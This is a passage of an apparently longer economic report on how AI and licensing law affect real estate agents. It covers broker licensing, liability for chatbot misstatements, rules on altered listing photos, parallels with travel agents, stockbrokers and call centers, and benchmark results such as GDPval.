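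Being able to sue an agent is worth something, but it is a small part of what customers pay for. Agents limit what they promise. Listings typically state that the information is believed to be reliable but not guaranteed, and agents urge buyers to hire their own inspector, partly so that the inspector will be responsible for anything missed. Most of an agent's legal duties concern telling the truth about a house, so a client who sells for $15,000 less than a better negotiator would have got has little chance of winning a lawsuit.

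### AI and the license

Whether an AI program needs a license depends on what it does and how the company behind it earns money. The judge in the ForSaleByOwner.com case drew on earlier rulings about investment newsletters that distinguished general information from judgment exercised for a particular person. A program that publishes the same price estimates to everyone resembles a newsletter. One that uses details of a homeowner's house, debts and moving date to recommend a counteroffer of $395,000 is much closer to a broker. If the company charges the homeowner for that advice, and especially if it takes a percentage of the price, the statutory definitions of a broker probably apply.

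Software can't hold the license. A California applicant for a broker's license must be at least 18 and honest, submit fingerprints, and pass a written examination that the state may not waive. A company can be licensed, but only through a person who qualifies. The California and Texas definitions don't limit how many sales one broker may answer for, though, or how much of the work a program may do. The law would allow a company to have software handle most of the communication on thousands of sales if licensed people supervised and took responsibility. The rules on supervision might make that difficult at that scale, since a broker who never read the messages could hardly claim to have supervised them.

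When a homeowner asks a general-purpose chatbot to draft a counteroffer, then edits and sends it, the owner does the negotiating, and the chatbot's maker receives a subscription fee that doesn't depend on the sale. The closest comparison is a how-to book, although a book can't respond to the buyer's last offer. Neither website case settles how licensing law applies here. Regulators would have trouble stopping this use anyway, because the law has always allowed owners to negotiate their own sales.

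### Who answers for a chatbot's false statement

If a brokerage's chatbot wrongly tells a buyer that a house has never flooded, the buyer would have much the same claim as if an employee had written the message. Legislators have begun to stop companies from arguing in their defense that the program acted on its own. Utah's 2024 law on AI prevents a company from defending itself against a consumer protection charge by blaming a statement on generative AI. A California law in force since January 1, 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the loss.

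In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$800 in all. The decision doesn't bind any American court, but a real estate regulator is unlikely to be more lenient toward a brokerage.

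The law is less clear when the false statement comes from a company that represents nobody. In *Patel v. Zillow* (2019), homeowners in Illinois argued that low Zestimates had made their houses harder to sell and that Zillow was appraising without a license. A federal appeals court ruled against them, partly because a Zestimate is an opinion about value and not a statement of fact. An owner who relies on a free estimate that is $28,800 too low will probably have nobody to sue. If an agent had recommended the same price, the owner might not win a lawsuit either, but could complain to a regulator that the agent had been careless.

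Insurance could become a bigger obstacle for AI companies than it is for agents. Agents make mistakes one house at a time, and insurers can charge premiums of a few hundred dollars because few agents make a mistake in any one year. A program that misread a zoning rule might repeat the error in every sale in a county before anyone noticed. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from policies they sell to businesses. If such exclusions spread to errors and omissions policies, a brokerage that let software advise clients would have to bear the risk itself or pay a person to check the work.

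### New rules on photos and price estimates

The new rules written specifically for home sales are narrower. California's AB 723, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires licensed agents and anyone working on their behalf to disclose conspicuously when they have digitally altered a photograph used to advertise a house, and to provide the original or a link to it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill (2025). The Beverly Hills Courier's *California’s New Disclosure Rule for Digitally Altered Real Estate Marketing* (2025) called the requirement the first of its kind in the nation and reported that violating it is a crime. The state Assembly's final vote was 64 to 2, according to LegiScan's *CA AB723* (2025). The California Association of Realtors had opposed the bill, according to the consultancy WAV Group. A follow-up Assembly bill proposed the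 same rules for rentals.

Legislators acted because AI has made it cheap to furnish an empty living room or remove a ceiling stain in a listing photo. Complying takes a label and a link, which cost far less than the thousands of dollars that real furniture can cost. But the law covers only license holders and their helpers. An owner selling without an agent could erase the same stain without breaking this law, although a buyer who was misled might still sue for fraud. In this case, regulation puts a small burden on agents that owners selling their own homes avoid.

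NAR's code of ethics already required Realtors to give a true picture in their advertising. That rule covers an invented sea view, however the agent produced it, but NAR enforces its code only against its own members.

Six federal agencies adopted the rule on automated valuation models, which took effect on October 1, 2025. Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025) explains that the rule applies to mortgage lenders, and to companies that package mortgages for sale to investors, when they use software to value a borrower's main home. The Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) requires these companies to have policies to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against data manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples, and comply with laws against discrimination.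 The rule sets no maximum error for the estimates.

The rule covers decisions about mortgages, so it doesn't apply to the Zestimate that a homeowner looks up out of curiosity or to the price that Opendoor offers for a house. It doesn't affect anything an agent does, either. The workers whose jobs it comes closest to are appraisers, whom lenders sometimes replace with software, and the rule lets lenders keep doing so if they meet its standards.

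### Which tasks the law blocks

A license is too easy to get to keep many people out. The country has well over a million agents, and California lets applicants who fail the examination retake it as often as they like. California's broker's license is more demanding, requiring eight college-level courses and either two years of full-time experience or a college degree. This restricts who can run a brokerage, but plenty of qualified people would take a salary from a technology company.

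| Task | Owner selling alone | Company without a license | Licensed company using software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertise the house for a flat fee | Allowed | Allowed under the California and New Hampshire rulings | Allowed |
| Suggest an asking price | Allowed | Free general estimates allowed; paid written opinions can require a license | Allowed |
| Negotiate for a seller or buyer, for pay | Owner negotiates directly | Blocked | Allowed, but a licensed person must answer for it |
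| Take a percentage when the house sells | Does not arise | Blocked | Allowed |
| Describe the house to buyers | Allowed, with liability for fraud | Allowed for ads the owner writes | Allowed, with a licensee's duties |

The law blocks companies only in the third column, and a company can leave that column by hiring a broker. For a licensed company, the law adds costs for supervision, insurance and disclosure, and some states also require a few services or ban rebates. Every brokerage bears these costs, whether people or software do the work. They would matter most to a company that wanted to run with almost no staff, because it would still need licensed people in every state where it did business.

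Most sellers in Britain also hire an agent, even though agents there don't need a license. Consumer protection law still forbids British agents from lying about a house.

Neither the California nor the Texas definition mentions the MLS. The MLS has its own private rules, which would still keep owners out if every state repealed its license law.

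## Comparison with travel agents and stockbrokers

Travel agents and stockbrokers both lost most of the fee that had supported them, and forecasters have often expected real estate agents to be next. In March 2024, a week after NAR settled the commission lawsuit, Andrew Spieler, a finance professor at Hofstra University, told Lake (2024) that real estate agents and travel agents had both been "gatekeepers" of information and that the internet had made both unnecessary. The article was headlined *Real-estate agents are going extinct just like travel agents did*, but Spieler only expected the trade to shrink and thought agents could still make a sale less stressful.

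Airlines began cutting travel agents' pay before they sold any tickets online, which casts doubt on the argument's assumption that agents declined because customers could look up fares themselves.

### How the airlines stopped paying

For decades, airfares included the travel agent's commission, and passengers paid the same whether they booked with an agency or directly with the airline, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Recommendations Concerning Travel Agents* (2005). Airlines accepted this because agencies cost them less than employing a large sales force. Before the government deregulated fares in 1978, the airlines had agreed among themselves to hold commissions to about 7%. Afterward they had to compete for agents' favor, and the rate rose to about 10% plus bonuses, according to the record of a U.S. House hearing.

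Four major airlines together lost nearly $2 billion in 1994 (Travel Weekly's *Hard to love*). In February 1995 Delta capped travel agents' commissions at $50 for a domestic round trip, although agents still wrote tickets for about eight in ten passengers on most big airlines (Los Angeles Times' *Delta Caps Travel Agent Commissions* (1995)). The other carriers matched the cap within five days, according to Travel Weekly's *Paul Ruden*, an interview with a travel agents' lawyer.

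More cuts followed. *The Travel Agency System Today* (2002), a chapter in the report of a panel that Congress had asked to study agents' finances, lists the dates. The last two columns here apply each rule to two domestic round trips:

| From | Base commission | On a $400 ticket | On a $1,000 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 1995 | 10% | $40 | $100 |
| February 1995 | 10%, up to $50 | $40 | $50 |
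| September 1997 | 8%, up to $50 | $32 | $50 |
| October 1999 | 5%, up to $50 | $20 | $50 |
| August 2001 | 5%, up to $20 | $20 | $20 |
| March 2002 | None | $0 | $0 |

Travel agents had the same motive as real estate agents to steer customers, but they didn't manage to punish the airlines for capping commissions. Delta lost no agency business after its cap. TWA went back to the old rates for several months after settling an antitrust case, but its sales did not rise, so it brought back the cap. This is a weak test, because TWA was in bankruptcy for part of 1995, which may have put passengers off. Still, the airlines' experience contrasts with Boston, where low offers to buyer's agents made houses harder to sell.

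Travel agents could not easily steer customers away from airlines that cut commissions, partly because a traveler who wants to reach Denver on Friday will notice if the agent suggests a worse flight at a higher fare. Nearly every airline had also made the same cut, so agents had few better-paying flights to recommend. An airline could tell from thousands of bookings within weeks whether it was losing passengers because of the cut. But a homeowner with one house to sell can't tell whether a low commission is the reason it has sat unsold for two months. The agents' antitrust suits against the airlines ended in an $86 million settlement, less than five days of the commissions agents earned in 1997.

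### How the web completed the cuts

Airline websites offered only information in 1995, and online booking began a year later. Electronic tickets, introduced in 1995, removed the need to mail paper tickets to people who booked at home. Airlines then drew customers to their sites with bonus miles and web-only fares, which travel agents said were sometimes hundreds of dollars lower than any they could offer. The share of tickets booked online rose from 7% in 1999 to 30% in 2002, according to GAO's *Airline Ticketing* (2003). Over those years, the average major airline's cost of selling tickets fell from $733 million to $544 million.

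By March 2002 airlines could do without many of the agents they had depended on in 1995. Delta ended its base commission that month, and an analyst told Airline Business that the major airlines could save $900 million a year if they all did the same. Seven more of the ten largest US carriers soon followed, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. They kept paying bonuses to agencies that sold large volumes. In a statement on AccessWDUN, a Georgia news site, Delta said electronic sales cost much less and predicted that travel agents would "continue to thrive" by serving customers who valued their expertise.

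Travel agents replaced the commission with service fees. Fewer than 3% had charged one before 1995, and the panel expected 95% to do so by 2002. Its consultant found that leisure travelers would mostly tolerate $25 but might balk at $40. With a $25 fee, a $400 seat cost $425 through an agent and $400 or less on the airline's site, so passengers could now save money by not using an agent. Most home buyers still can't count on saving money that way, because the seller usually pays the buyer's agent.

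### What happened to travel agents' jobs

The number of travel agencies fell from a peak of 23,937 in 1994 to 16,470 in June 2002. Jobs began to fall later. The figures below come from the travel agency series in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Administrative and Support and Waste Management and Remediation Services*, which includes self-employed people and office staff as well as agents:

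| Year | Jobs at US travel agencies |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 143,500 |
| 1995 | 179,600 |
| 1997 (peak) | 191,600 |
| 2000 | 185,200 |
| 2002 | 144,500 |
| 2010 | 92,600 |
| 2019 | 107,000 |
| 2021 | 68,900 |
| 2025 | 93,800 |

Travel agencies' commission income fell before their customers left. They sold a record $83.5 billion of air tickets in 2000 but earned $4.8 billion in commissions, down from $6.6 billion in 1997. In the fee pool equation, the commission rate had fallen while the value of sales was still rising. The recession and the September 11 attacks then reduced air travel just as online booking was spreading, so nobody can say exactly how many of the 40,700 jobs lost between 2000 and 2002 were due to each.

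The decline was also uneven. According to GAO, annual sales at agencies that sold less than $2 million of air travel fell 32% between 1995 and the early 2000s, while sales at those that sold more than $50 million almost doubled. The big agencies still received bonuses from the airlines and served business travelers, whose trips are harder to arrange.

Travel agents did not disappear either. Jobs at agencies halved in thirteen years and have since stayed around 2010 levels, except during the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile, *Travel Agents*, counted 61,500 agents in 2025 and projects almost no change by 2035. Travel Weekly's *Travel agencies exceeded $100 billion in air sales last year* (2026) reports that agencies sold a record $100.4 billion of air tickets in 2025. That figure includes online agencies, though, and consumer prices have risen by more than 80%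 since 2000, so real sales have fallen a lot.

The number of travel agency locations fell more sharply than the number of travel agent jobs. ARC, the clearinghouse that settles agents' ticket payments, counted 9,893 locations, including online agencies, in *April U.S. Travel Agency Air Ticket Sales Surpass $10 Billion* (2026). The Department of Transportation put the number at about 25,000 in 2005, apparently also counting locations.

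### Stockbrokers after May 1975

Until 1975, stock exchange rules fixed the commissions that brokers charged the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, ended fixed rates on May 1 of that year over the industry's objections, according to the SEC Historical Society's *In the Midst of Revolution*. The New York Stock Exchange had threatened to sue the government to stop the change. Afterward, brokers often cut their commissions by half or more, and business boomed, according to Zweig's *The Day Wall Street Changed Forever*.

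Pension funds and other large investors got the biggest fee cuts at first, because they could take a lot of business elsewhere. According to Financial History (2025), Muriel Siebert, who ran a small brokerage, cut these customers' fees by 40% and faced ridicule from other brokers and a backlash from the firm that processed her trades. Charles Schwab opened his first brokerage office that September and became the best-known discounter for ordinary investors. Online trading pushed fees down further in the 1990s, and in the mid-2010s the startup Robinhood began charging no commission. In October 2019 Schwab cut its online commission from $4.95 to zero, and its main rivals did the same within days.

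Schwab could afford to make trading free because it expected to lose only 3% to 4% of its revenue. Most of its income came from interest on customers' uninvested cash and from fees for managing investments, and free trading brought in money to manage.

Investors still pay for advice. Official counts show about 94,000 personal financial advisers in the United States in 2000 and more than 300,000 by the mid-2020s. Some of that growth came from firms calling their brokers advisers, but the number of securities sales agents also grew over that period, so the change of title can't explain all of it. Advisers commonly charge 1% of a client's investments a year, or $4,000 on $400,000. Since about 2010, "robo-advisers" have chosen investments by algorithm for around a quarter of that, and the number of human advisers has kept growing.

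Ending fixed rates did not by itself make real estate commissions collapse. The Supreme Court ruled against fixed commissions in 1950, in a case about the Washington, D.C., real estate board, but Boston's typical rate stayed at 5% for decades afterward. A share of stock is the same whichever broker buys it, and the seller does not know or care what the buyer's broker charges, but a house sale usually needs the cooperation of the other side's agent, who might avoid a discount broker's listings.

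### The three trades compared

| | Real estate agents | Travel agents | Stockbrokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the middleman | Usually the seller, for both agents | The airline until 2002, then mostly the traveler | The investor |
| Who can refuse to pay | Each seller alone, at the risk of a slower sale | A few airlines, each with millions of tickets to sell | Any investor, by switching to a cheaper broker |
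| How standard the product is | Every house is different | The same seat whoever sells it | Identical shares |
| How often customers buy | A few times in a lifetime | Often every year | From a few to hundreds of trades a year |
| Cost of a mistake | Often tens of thousands of dollars | Usually a few hundred dollars | Small for a badly handled trade, large for a bad investment |
| Licensing | Every state | Some states require a license or registration | Examination and registration nationwide |
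| Does a rival channel reach the whole market? | No, because owners can't list in the MLS themselves | Largely, through airline sites and online agencies | Yes, because discount brokers trade in the same market |

Licensing explains the outcomes least well. Stockbrokers had to pass examinations and register, but their transaction fee still fell to zero. Estate agents in Britain have survived without licensing.

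The fee fell where someone could refuse to pay it and still reach the whole market. Sellers in Madison could nearly do this through the owners' website. Whether people still want advice seems to depend more on how large a mistake they could make. The possible mistake is large in housing and investing, where advisers have thrived, and small when booking a flight. But with only three trades to compare, several explanations fit equally well, and the table can't show how much each one matters.

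### Call centers since 2023

Call center workers have no license or commission to protect them. The company that receives the calls pays for the service and can replace workers with software without asking callers. In this respect, call centers are more like the airlines' arrangement with travel agents than like a home sale.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, put the number of call center workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, the only such declines the firm has recorded since 2009. The decline started in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, call center jobs grew in line with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, and have since stalled or fallen while the other jobs kept growing.

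That comparison makes a general slump an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. In the Philippines, contact centers and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Companies may be cutting jobs at home and moving some of the remaining work to the Philippines, so employment could grow there while falling worldwide. The article also cites a study in which AI assistance let support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour. Whether that reduces employment depends on how much more customer service companies buy when it gets cheaper.

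The first few years of a decline in jobs are a poor guide to how far it will go. Three years after their peak, jobs at American travel agencies were only 3% lower, but two years after that they were 25% lower. The 5% drop in call center jobs, which may look small for work so exposed to chatbots, could also grow, though a recession and a terrorist attack sped up the fall in travel agency jobs, so call centers won't necessarily follow the same path.

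### What a forecaster could have known in 1995

Several rows of the comparison table were common knowledge in 1995. Houses differed from one another, people seldom sold them, mistakes were expensive, and real estate brokers ran the MLS. Stock commissions had been deregulated for twenty years, and discount brokers had lowered the price of a trade without putting stockbrokers out of work. In February 1995, before Baen and Guttery published their forecast, newspapers reported that airlines such as Delta could cut travel agents' pay on their own. Forecasters could have seen that no home buyer or seller had similar power over real estate agents.

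Other differences are clear only in hindsight. Travel agency employment was still growing in 1995, so anyone making the comparison then had to predict that both travel agents and real estate agents would decline. Nobody knew how quickly passengers would accept electronic tickets, or that airlines would stop paying base commissions altogether. A website where owners listed their own houses might have grown into a rival to the MLS, and the portals might not have relied on agents for their revenue. Good measurements of what happened to houses with low commission offers came much later.

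By 2024, buyers had been able to search listings online for about two decades, and their use of agents had risen. Ken Johnson, a former broker and an associate dean at Florida Atlantic University, told Fortune that the industry would have "a little shake-up" and then find a way to do business much as before. His forecast has held up better than Spieler's so far.

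## AI in home sales, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months economists and banks were estimating how much of each occupation's work such a program could do. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, software that learns from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions. Frey and Osborne had counted negotiation and persuasion among the skills computers lacked, but a language model can write a counteroffer or a sales pitch, so economists and banks now made different assumptions about which tasks are hard for a machine.

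### Exposure scores and bank estimates

Most of these estimates measure task exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, went through the tasks in O\*NET. They called a task directly exposed if a language model alone could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. Some tasks would need extra software built around the model to reach the same saving, and these count for half in the middle version of their score:

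exposure = (directly exposed tasks + ½ × tasks that need extra software) / all tasks

An agent might have ten tasks, of which four, such as writing the listing, are directly exposed and two, such as showing the house, are not exposed. The other four, such as comparing recent sales, need software connected to the MLS, so each counts as half. The score is (4 + 2) / 10, or 0.6. By such measures, about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half. The score doesn't show whether a tool helps agents or replaces them, and Eloundou and colleagues did not claim that it did.

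Two other studies looked at what people ask chatbots to do. Microsoft researchers matched 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to the work activities of each occupation, and scored occupations by how often and how well the chatbot helped (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025, *Working with AI*). The 40 highest-scoring occupations included ticket agents and travel clerks, concierges, and counter and rental clerks, but not real estate agents. Anthropic researchers studied millions of conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*). About 37% concerned computing work, which employs about 3% of workers. Each study covers users of one product during one period, so a low score may only mean that agents were slow to try it.

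In March 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 31% of the tasks in sales occupations, the group that includes real estate agents, compared with 25% across all American jobs and 46% in office support. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that AI could automate 37% of tasks in real estate and save $34 billion by 2030. That analysis covered property investment trusts and commercial real estate firms, so it is weak evidence about agents who sell family houses.

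### An executive who expects fewer agents

In July 2026, Michael Liebowitz, chief executive of the large New York brokerage Douglas Elliman, announced a technology overhaul and a new company that runs on Google's AI. He said the changes would lead to layoffs and that he ultimately expected the industry to need fewer agents (Wall and Elo, 2026, *Elliman's AI overhaul raises questions about future of agents*).

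The predicted layoffs are separate from the predicted wider decline in agents. The layoffs concern back-office and business staff, whom Elliman employs and can dismiss. Elliman has less to gain from having fewer agents, since it doesn't pay those who sell nothing. Liebowitz gave no date or number for the wider decline, and he was promoting a new AI company at the time. Wall and Elo found that AI did not yet appear to be pushing agents out.

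### How GDPval tested agents' work

Exposure scores rest on someone's judgment of what a model could do. OpenAI's GDPval is a more direct test that compares a model's work with that of an experienced professional. Its 44 occupations include real estate sales agents and real estate brokers.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each of the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, could be done on a computer. Real estate agents could therefore qualify even if they spent a large part of the week driving, opening doors and meeting people.

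People with at least four years of experience in each occupation, and 14 on average, wrote tasks based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Each went through about five rounds of human review. The full set has 30 tasks per occupation, and OpenAI published five per occupation, 220 in all. The average published task takes a professional about seven hours.

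Other professionals from the same occupation graded the published tasks. They read the request and ranked two or more products without being told which came from a person. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model tried every task three times and three people graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task for each model. Graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time.

In the first results, experts judged the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Scores then rose quickly:

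| Model or date | Wins and ties against professionals, all 44 occupations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 47.6% |
| Best model on a 2026 conference poster | about 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 84.9% |

The 74% comes from Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 poster on *GDPval*, and the last two rows come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. These figures count ties as successes. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, notes that the public leaderboard also includes a measure that counts only wins.

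Newer models have mostly been compared with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* rates models on the same tasks with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, nearly level with Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The scale sets one older, cheaper model at 1600. By the usual Elo formula, Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with that model. The benchmark doesn't rate human professionals, so it shows that models are still improving but not how far ahead of people they are.

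### The real estate tasks

Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026), in *ORQA*, list GDPval results by occupation. Models won half or more of the comparisons on tasks for real estate sales agents, but 25% to 49% on tasks for brokers. Frey and Osborne also scored the two occupations differently, but the gap in GDPval is probably due to its small number of tasks. With five published tasks per occupation, the choice of tasks alone could move a result by up to about 20 points either way. Some of the tasks may not involve homes, since the occupations include commercial property and the real estate expert quoted by Patwardhan and colleagues is a commercial broker.

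Krishnan and colleagues also tested what models know without looking anything up. They wrote six-option multiple-choice questions from the publications of regulators, licensing boards and professional bodies, and gave them to fifteen models. The best model got 62.4% right across all occupations. The models got 32.6% right on questions for real estate sales agents and 28.4% on those for brokers, while guessing would get about 17%. The test has only about four questions per occupation, and a model with web access would surely do better. Still, a disclosure letter written by a model can read well and contain the wrong rule.

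GDPval leaves out much of what real estate agents do. Its tasks exclude physical work, communication between people, and work that needs proprietary software, which for an agent would include the MLS. Each request comes with full instructions and the relevant files. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests and left out some context, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what it needed. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* noted that models did less well in occupations that depend on building relationships and working out what a client really wants. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) cautions that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down.

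### How much time a good draft saves

Patwardhan and colleagues give a formula for the time a professional needs when a model makes the first attempt:

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the time the model takes, R is the time a professional takes to check the result, w is the chance that the result is good enough, and H is the time the task takes without help. On the published tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. The last column below assumes that GPT-5.5 takes as long as GPT-5 and that checking its work is no quicker.

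| Minutes per task | Without AI | With GPT-5 | With GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's work | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Checking | 0 | 109 | 109 |
| Doing it over when the draft fails | 404 | 246 | 61 |
| Total | 404 | 360 | 175 |

GPT-5 saved about a tenth of the time, and GPT-5.5 would save more than half. Most of the remaining work is checking, which requires a professional. An owner selling a first house can get the same draft but can't judge it as well as a professional can. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing work rated about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, so roughly one in 55 of all its work products was rated catastrophic.

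The time saved on a whole sale is smaller, because AI speeds up only part of the job. If desk work takes 40% of an agent's hours on a sale, which is a guess, and AI cuts it by 57%, the agent saves 23% of the total. A sale that used to take 40 hours would take 31. Even if AI did all of the desk work instantly, the agent would still have 24 hours of other work.

### What AI does at each step of a sale

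Buyers first encounter AI when they search for a home. Zillow began accepting searches in ordinary sentences in January 2023, and in October 2025 it released an app inside ChatGPT. Users can ask the chatbot for a three-bedroom house under $400,000 with a short drive to a certain hospital, and get photographs and a map. To arrange a visit, they go to Zillow, which can still pass the enquiry to an agent. The listings still come from the MLSs and brokerages, and some people in the industry questioned whether the rules on using those listings allowed Zillow to show them inside another company's product.

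Clients now argue with their agents about price. New York brokers told The Real Deal that clients rely on chatbots to decide what to ask or offer, and that the estimates are often wrong or misleading. Wall and Elo reported that John Walkup, co-founder of the data firm UrbanDigs, compared these clients to early GPS users "driving into lakes". Brokers have an interest in criticizing chatbots, but a general chatbot usually lacks the MLS's full sales records, and nothing suggests that it would beat the Zestimate. Specialized software has trouble with pricing too. In 2019 Compass considered a tool to predict how long a home would stay on the market at a given asking price, and shelved it. Provost and Ipeirotis, who helped make that decision, explain the general difficulty in *AI Strategy* (2026). Checking a prediction about the effect of an action requires knowing what would have happened otherwise,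 and nobody can observe how the same house would have sold at the same moment if it had been listed for $20,000 more.

Writing and pictures were the easiest work for agents to hand over to AI. Agents use chatbots to write listing descriptions, social media posts and neighborhood guides, and image software to add furniture to photos of empty rooms. Compass also considered a tool that would show buyers what a house could look like after a renovation.

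Software can also answer enquiries. It can text a buyer back within seconds at night, ask about budget and timing, and pass serious buyers to an agent in the morning. Follow Up Boss, a customer database for agents that Zillow bought in 2023, can draft these messages. Scheduling was already partly automatic because agents had long booked visits through services such as ShowingTime, but someone usually has to let the buyer in. Electronic lockboxes on American houses generally open only for licensed agents and others with approved access. Opendoor lets buyers unlock many of its own houses with a phone because nobody lives in them.

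Agents use AI to draft contracts and produce data reports, and buyers use it to explain clauses or turn an inspection report into a list of repairs. Brokers told Han (2026), in *Consumers use AI in homebuying, agents shift to advisor role*, that these lists can miss local labor costs and customs. A buyer may demand $9,000 for work that a local contractor does for $4,000, and a seller with another offer will take that offer instead.

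In negotiation, a chatbot can suggest a counteroffer, write the message and rehearse the other side's likely objections. Nobody seems to have measured whether users get better prices. The Madison and Stanford studies found that owners bargained about as well as agents, so the gain from a better adviser may be small for most of them. It could be larger for inexperienced or nervous buyers.

| Step | What AI does by late 2026 | What still needs a person |
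|---|---|---|
| Search | Finds listings from a description in plain words | Seeing the house |
| Price | Gives an estimate and an argument for it | Judging condition and recent local sales |
| Listing | Writes the text, edits the pictures | Checking facts, labeling altered images in California |
| Enquiries | Answers and sorts them at any hour | Meeting the serious buyers |
| Visits | Books the time | Usually, opening the door |
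| Paperwork | Drafts and explains contracts, summarizes reports | Legal responsibility and local rules |
| Negotiation | Suggests terms and writes messages | Deciding, and dealing with the other side |

General-purpose AI agents, which act on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions, could combine several of these steps. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, introduced in July 2025, could operate websites and fill in forms, and assistants that send email and make purchases through a user's own accounts have since become available to ordinary subscribers. A buyer could have one write to twenty listing agents, request the disclosure documents and schedule Saturday visits. It could not enter a house or notice a smell in the basement, and most of the people answering its emails would be real estate agents.

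### Start-ups and owners who use a chatbot

A few companies sell AI as a replacement for the buyer's agent. reAlpha introduced an assistant called Claire in Florida in 2024 and advertised purchases with no buyer's agent fee. It can also earn money from the same buyers through its mortgage and title businesses. Homa, also active in Florida, helps buyers compare prices and prepare offers without an agent. Ridley, which started in Colorado, helps sellers price and market their own houses.

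A buyer without an agent saves money only if the seller passes on the commission that would have gone to the buyer's side. On the $400,000 house, the buyer has to negotiate that $10,000 into a lower price or a credit. This has been easier since the 2024 rule change, but a seller who never planned to pay a buyer's agent has no commission savings to pass on.

None of these companies has had a large enough share of sales to show up in national figures, and a licensed company's customers may appear in those figures as having used an agent anyway.

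The best-known home sale made with a chatbot's help took place in Cooper City, Florida. The owner told reporters in 2026 that ChatGPT had advised him on pricing, repairs, timing and advertising, and that he had a contract within five days. He had a lawyer review the paperwork. The sale shows that a capable owner can sell without an agent, but thousands of owners in Madison had already done so by 2004 with a $150 website and no AI. The Cooper City sale doesn't show what the house would have sold for with an agent. A quick sale can also mean the price was too low, and owners who got similar advice but couldn't sell are less likely to have spoken to reporters.

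### Agents' use of AI and what it has produced

Most agents now use AI in some form, though estimates vary. Brokerage leaders reported that 97% of their agents use it, up from 80% in 2024 (Davis 2026, *Brokerage AI adoption rises, productivity gains remain uneven*). Other surveys put the share at 82% (cited in Pipitone 2026, *These 2 types of Realtors are emerging in the AI era*). Both figures count agents who have used a chatbot once along with those who use one all day, and brokerage leaders have a reason to make their firms look modern.

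The reported benefits are more modest. Davis, using data from RPR, a property data company that NAR owns, writes that marketing is the most common use and that productivity gains are concentrated among a small group of heavy users. Pipitone, who interviewed agents around the country, similarly found that most had added AI to their routine but few had rebuilt their work around it. *AI real estate use broadens, but most professionals say it falls short* (Delozier, 2026) covers a survey in which only 35% of real estate respondents called AI genuinely helpful, though that was the highest share of any industry in the comparison.

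The best-documented revenue gain is at Compass, whose software flags which of an agent's contacts are most likely to sell their homes soon, so that the agent can call them first. Provost and Ipeirotis report that these recommendations came to account for at least $100 million a year in gross commission revenue, or about 2% of Compass's 2024 revenue of $5.6 billion. They helped choose the project and acknowledge that the case is not an independent test.

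The larger doubt is whether the figure reflects new sales. The recommendations probably created few, because the software looks for people who are already about to sell. Some of them would have called their Compass agent anyway. Others would have hired a different agent, so Compass took that revenue from another firm. If agents mostly compete for the same customers, as Hsieh and Moretti argued, a tool that helps one firm win them will push its rivals to buy one too. Compass has spent nearly $1 billion on its technology, according to Wall and Elo, and other brokerages are also investing heavily.

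Researchers could get better evidence by giving an AI tool to randomly chosen agents and comparing their sales with other agents' sales a year later. The surveys and the Compass figures are weaker evidence because the heavy users Davis describes may have been better agents before they had AI.

### What consumers say they would do

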